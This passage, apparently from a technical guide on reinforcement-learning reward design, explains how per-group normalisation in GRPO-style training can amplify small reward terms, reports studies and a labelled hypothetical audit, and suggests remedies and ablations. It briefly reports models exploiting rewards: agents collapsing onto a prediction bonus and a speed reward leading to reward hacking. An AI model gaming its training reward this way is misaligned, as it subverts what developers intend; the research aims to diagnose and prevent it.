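| Wrong | 0 | −0.99 | +0.34 | −0.87 |

With separate normalisation and equal weights, training favours the shortest wrong answer and discourages the longest right one. Making every charge a hundred times smaller would not change these numbers. A developer who wants a term to stay small must apply its weight after normalisation, as in the last column. This also caps the term in unanimous groups, where the advantages would run from +0.13 to −0.13. (GDPO's batch step then rescales all of these by a common factor.)

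Rare events get the largest boost. If 15 of 16 responses are well formed, the format term contributes −3.87 to the advantage of the one that is not. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training agents for caregivers, treats this as a strength, because a rare safety violation should not be lost among larger rewards. The same boost may be unwanted when the rare event is a missing tag. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the developer has to decide for each term whether a small difference should have a large effect.

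Normalising each reward term separately does protect against one failure of GRPO, which normalises their sum. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that terms which pull in opposite directions can shrink the standard deviation of the sum and so amplify noise. Suppose two long answers are right and two short ones are wrong. The long answers earn 1 each for correctness, plus 0 and 0.02 for brevity, while the short ones earn only 0.98 and 1 for brevity. The totals are 1, 1.02, 0.98 and 1, which GRPO turns into advantages of 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0, so a difference of 0.02 in brevity determines the update. With separate normalisation, the two goals still conflict, but all four advantages are within about 0.02 of zero, so that small difference has little effect.

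GDPO has helped where the terms are all useful and differ mainly in scale. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without an answer key, using agreement between sampled answers as one reward and the model's confidence as the other. When they added the rewards before normalising, confidence had roughly ten times as much effect on the gradient and accuracy suffered. Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, restored the balance, but training still broke down at around step 240 until they added a penalty to keep the model exploring. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator to follow its prompts and to make pictures people like. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, while GDPO improved both.

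*CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes another normalisation, based on correlations between the rewards. When applied to GDPO's batch step, it multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number. It can therefore change the size of an update but not which responses the update favours. The paper claims only that the two methods are compatible.

### A bonus that destroyed the task at every weight

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Success earned 10 and failure 0. At each step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next, and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. This bonus adds up to at most 0.1 over an episode, so it looks harmless. The theorem for potential-based shaping doesn't apply, despite the resemblance, because the "potential" here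 depends on the agent's own predictions.

With the usual GRPO normalisation, every run that kept this bonus collapsed. The agents learned to predict perfectly, used all 50 steps, and completed no tasks. When every attempt at a task failed, only the small terms differed, and normalisation enlarged them. Predictable places then became more attractive, which led to more failures and more such groups. Weights from 0.01 to 0.1 all produced advantages of about 7 to 9 and the same collapse. (Advantages could be so large because the code normalised over as many as 200 separate steps.)

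Wang then varied the set-up. The table shows success rates at the end of training for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Set-up | Success |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 49.5% |
| Bonus | 1.0% |
| Bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No bonus, without dividing | 52.6% |
| Bonus, leaving out groups where every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Bonus, quickly reduced to zero early in training | 40.1% |
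| Bonus, normalised separately and capped | 31.2% and 42.2% in two runs |
| Random noise with the same spread as the bonus | 23.4% |

Most rows come from a single run and have a standard error of about 3 points, so the top three healthy results are indistinguishable. The bonus added nothing even when it was safe. Random noise halved success without causing full collapse, which suggests that amplified variation is harmful by itself and does more harm when the agent can learn to control it.

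Reducing the weight slowly did not work. The agent was already failing by the time the weight fell to 0.068, and it never recovered after the bonus reached zero. Switching to the safer normalisation after a collapse did not help an agent recover either.

### Comparing the remedies

The next table shows the largest advantage under several remedies for each of the two groups of four from the start of this section. Ideally, this advantage would be small.

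| Remedy | All correct, small length charges | All wrong, one format bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None (usual GRPO) | +1.34 | +1.73 |
| No division | +0.015 | +0.075 |
| Division by the batch's standard deviation, if it is 0.45 | +0.03 | +0.17 |
| Separate normalisation, then a weight of 0.1 | +0.13 | +0.17 |
| Small terms paid only for correct answers | +1.34 | 0 |
| Groups left out unless correctness varies | 0 | 0 |

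Leaving out the division restores the written weights. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise. When the true values are close together, dividing by a small standard deviation turns noise into large advantages, so leaving out the division should help. Doing so improved quality and diversity with a learned reward model, and made little difference with a sparse and reliable reward. But Liu and colleagues' tool-calling result shows that without the division, a small term the model needs to learn may be too weak.

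*TRiMS* subtracts the group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This keeps updates steady in size without amplifying groups whose rewards barely vary. It seems the best default for a summed reward, although the paper introduced it for a different problem, where truncating responses had left very few correct answers per group.

Gating and multiplying both remove the reward for well-formed wrong answers. If correctness is 0 or 1, multiplying it by a factor for length or format has the same effect as gating. If correctness is a graded score, multiplying makes the other term count more for better answers. Neither method helps when all the answers are correct, but the developer can then give the full length reward to every answer under a limit, which removes small differences in reward before normalisation.

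A filter can remove groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, but it should check whether correctness varies, not whether the total reward does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, Dr. GRPO omits that division, and DAPO drops groups where the standard deviation is zero. If the reward includes a length penalty, the standard deviation of the total is almost never zero, so a filter on the total keeps groups in which every answer is equally correct or incorrect.

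In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a looser filter. They train diffusion language models, which can write several tokens at once, with rewards for accuracy and speed. They found that when every answer in a group is wrong, the speed reward dominates and often leads to reward hacking. Their filter keeps only groups with at least one correct answer and some variation in speed. It can keep groups in which every answer is correct, which makes sense when the aim is to find the fastest correct answer.

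A developer can also set a limit and let the training code find the weight. For an average length limit of 2,000 tokens, the code would update the length weight λ after each batch:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (average length − 2,000))

Here η is a small step size. The penalty grows while answers are too long and disappears when they are short enough. But under the usual GRPO normalisation, any positive λ gives the same advantages in an all-correct group, so changing λ can only switch the penalty on or off there. Gradual adjustment works only if the code applies λ after normalisation or omits the division by the group's standard deviation. The same is true of annealing a bonus towards zero and of phasing in a length penalty.

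### An audit of the training run

To find out which term is driving a model's behaviour, an engineer needs to log each term's value for each response before the code adds them up. Batch averages are not enough. Wang's agents received a penalty for invalid actions as well as the bonus, and because the runs logged only averages, nobody could calculate how much of the amplified signal came from each.

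With GRPO, each term's contribution to an advantage is its weighted value minus its group mean, divided by the standard deviation of the total. Call this a_k for term k. The contributions add up to the advantage A, so we can define the term's share over a batch as

share of k = Σ a_k A / Σ A²

with both sums over all responses. The shares add up to 1. In the all-correct group of four, the share of the length charge is 100%. In the group with three correct answers, it is −1%, where the minus sign means that the charge slightly narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers. The engineer should calculate shares separately for groups where all answers are correct, where all are wrong, and where they are mixed, and plot how common each kind of group is. Reading a few dozen responses with high advantages from the unanimous groups is often the quickest way to see what training is rewarding.

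Next, the engineer should score saved responses from several checkpoints with a measure of quality that is not part of the reward, such as a second answer checker or ratings from readers who don't know which checkpoint wrote each response. Gwak and Ritter used a similar test on the terms themselves. A language model graded the reasoning in correct responses without seeing which term had selected them. Responses chosen for the model's confidence beat randomly chosen correct ones by a net 13.2 percentage points. Responses chosen by the uncertainty pattern lost to random ones by 7.7 points, yet training on that pattern gave better results in several settings, so a term's agreement with quality is a poor guide to its effect on training.

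Only new training runs can establish whether a term drives the behaviour, and the basic comparison is between runs with and without it. Changing the term's weight is less reliable, since the weight may cancel out. Gwak and Ritter suggest a useful third run, in which the code calculates the term as usual and then shuffles its values among the responses that could have earned it. The advantages keep exactly the same spread but no longer favour any kind of response. If the shuffled run behaves like the original, the behaviour comes from the added noise rather than from what the term measures.

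Terms can also interact. In one of Liu and colleagues' coding experiments, adding a reward for code that runs without errors reduced errors from 25.0% to 20.3% under GRPO, but the share of overlong answers rose from 5.2% to 11.2%. To test a pair of terms, the engineer needs four runs: with both, with each alone, and with neither. The interaction is

(both) − (first alone) − (second alone) + (neither)

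If the interaction between two terms is zero, their effects add up. Five terms make ten pairs, so it makes sense to test only the pairs whose terms have large shares or pull in opposite directions.

Each set-up also needs several random seeds. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four ways of normalising on school mathematics. Their average accuracies were within 4 points of one another, but two runs of the same method differed by up to 1.8 points. The number of seeds needed depends on the task. Wang and colleagues, who had language models write reward functions, trained agents with every combination of five functions and five seeds. In the larger DoorKey grid, the choice of function explained about 96% of the variation in success, though with so few runs the figure could be as low as 66%. In their simulated robot tasks, random variation in training mattered more.

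### An invented example

In a hypothetical run, a team trains a model on mathematics using GRPO with groups of four. The reward is the one from the start of this section, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for good format, and subtracts 0.01 per 1,000 tokens.

| | Step 300 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 74% |
| Well-formed answers | 98% | 97% |
| Average length | 2,800 tokens | 900 tokens |
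| Average total reward | 0.87 | 0.83 |

A model that exploits a badly weighted reward increases its total reward, but this model's total fell. It saved 1,900 tokens, which added 0.019, and lost 0.06 in accuracy. That trade lowers the total under the written weights, so the team suspects the normalisation.

Of every 100 groups at step 600, 60 are all correct, 15 are all wrong and 25 are mixed. Only length varies in the all-correct groups. Of the 15 all-wrong groups, nine vary in format and six only in length. Every group has the same total of squared advantages, so counting groups gives a good estimate of each term's share, which is about 66% for length, 25% for correctness and 9% for format. The drop in accuracy also appears with a second answer checker, which rules out a problem with finding the answers. The team then trains three new runs of each set-up to step 600.

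| Set-up | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 74% | 900 tokens |
| Length charge cut to a tenth | 74% | 950 tokens |
| No length charge | 81% | 2,900 tokens |
| Length charges shuffled within each group | 80% | 2,800 tokens |
| No format bonus | 75% | 900 tokens |
| Neither length charge nor format bonus | 81% | 3,000 tokens |
| Original reward, divided by the batch's standard deviation | 80% | 2,300 tokens |

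Runs of the same set-up differ by up to 2 points. Removing the length penalty restores accuracy, but cutting it to a tenth has no effect, as expected from the cancellation. Shuffling the penalties does little harm, so the damage comes from the preference for short answers and not from noise. The interaction between length and format is 74 − 75 − 81 + 81 = −1 point, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

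The team concludes that the length penalty came to drive the behaviour through the all-correct groups. It keeps the reward and changes the normalisation, and answers still get about a fifth shorter. It leaves the format bonus unchanged for now but continues to monitor the all-wrong groups.

### Where an audit can mislead

A term's share of the advantage can differ from its share of the change in the model. Gwak and Ritter point out that the size of an update also depends on the gradients, the clipping and any separate KL penalty. Joarder and colleagues' method of comparing the gradients from each term gives a closer, more direct estimate. Larger advantages also do not necessarily mean better learning. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding artificial wrong answers to a group in which every answer is correct. With eight correct answers, the advantage of each rises from 0.33 when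 one wrong answer is added to 0.97 when eight are added, but according to the paper, maximising this advantage does not lead to the best performance.

Leaving a term out from the start of training can have a different effect from removing it later. Wang's agents did well if they never received the harmful bonus under the usual normalisation, but removing it after the collapse did not help. An engineer who wants to rescue a damaged model should test the change from a saved checkpoint, preferably one from before the decline.

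Testing terms one at a time or in pairs can miss an effect that needs three of them. Removing a term may also change nothing because another term teaches the same habit. For example, a model may keep boxing its answers after the format bonus is removed if the checker reads only boxed answers.

The audit also can't show that the evaluative reward measures the right thing. If correctness accounts for 95% of the advantage but the answer key is wrong, the shares will still look excellent. Only the independent measure of quality could reveal this, and it will fail if it has the same flaw as the reward, for example if it also gives higher scores to longer answers. Even if the audit accurately measures what each term does, the developer must still decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer.
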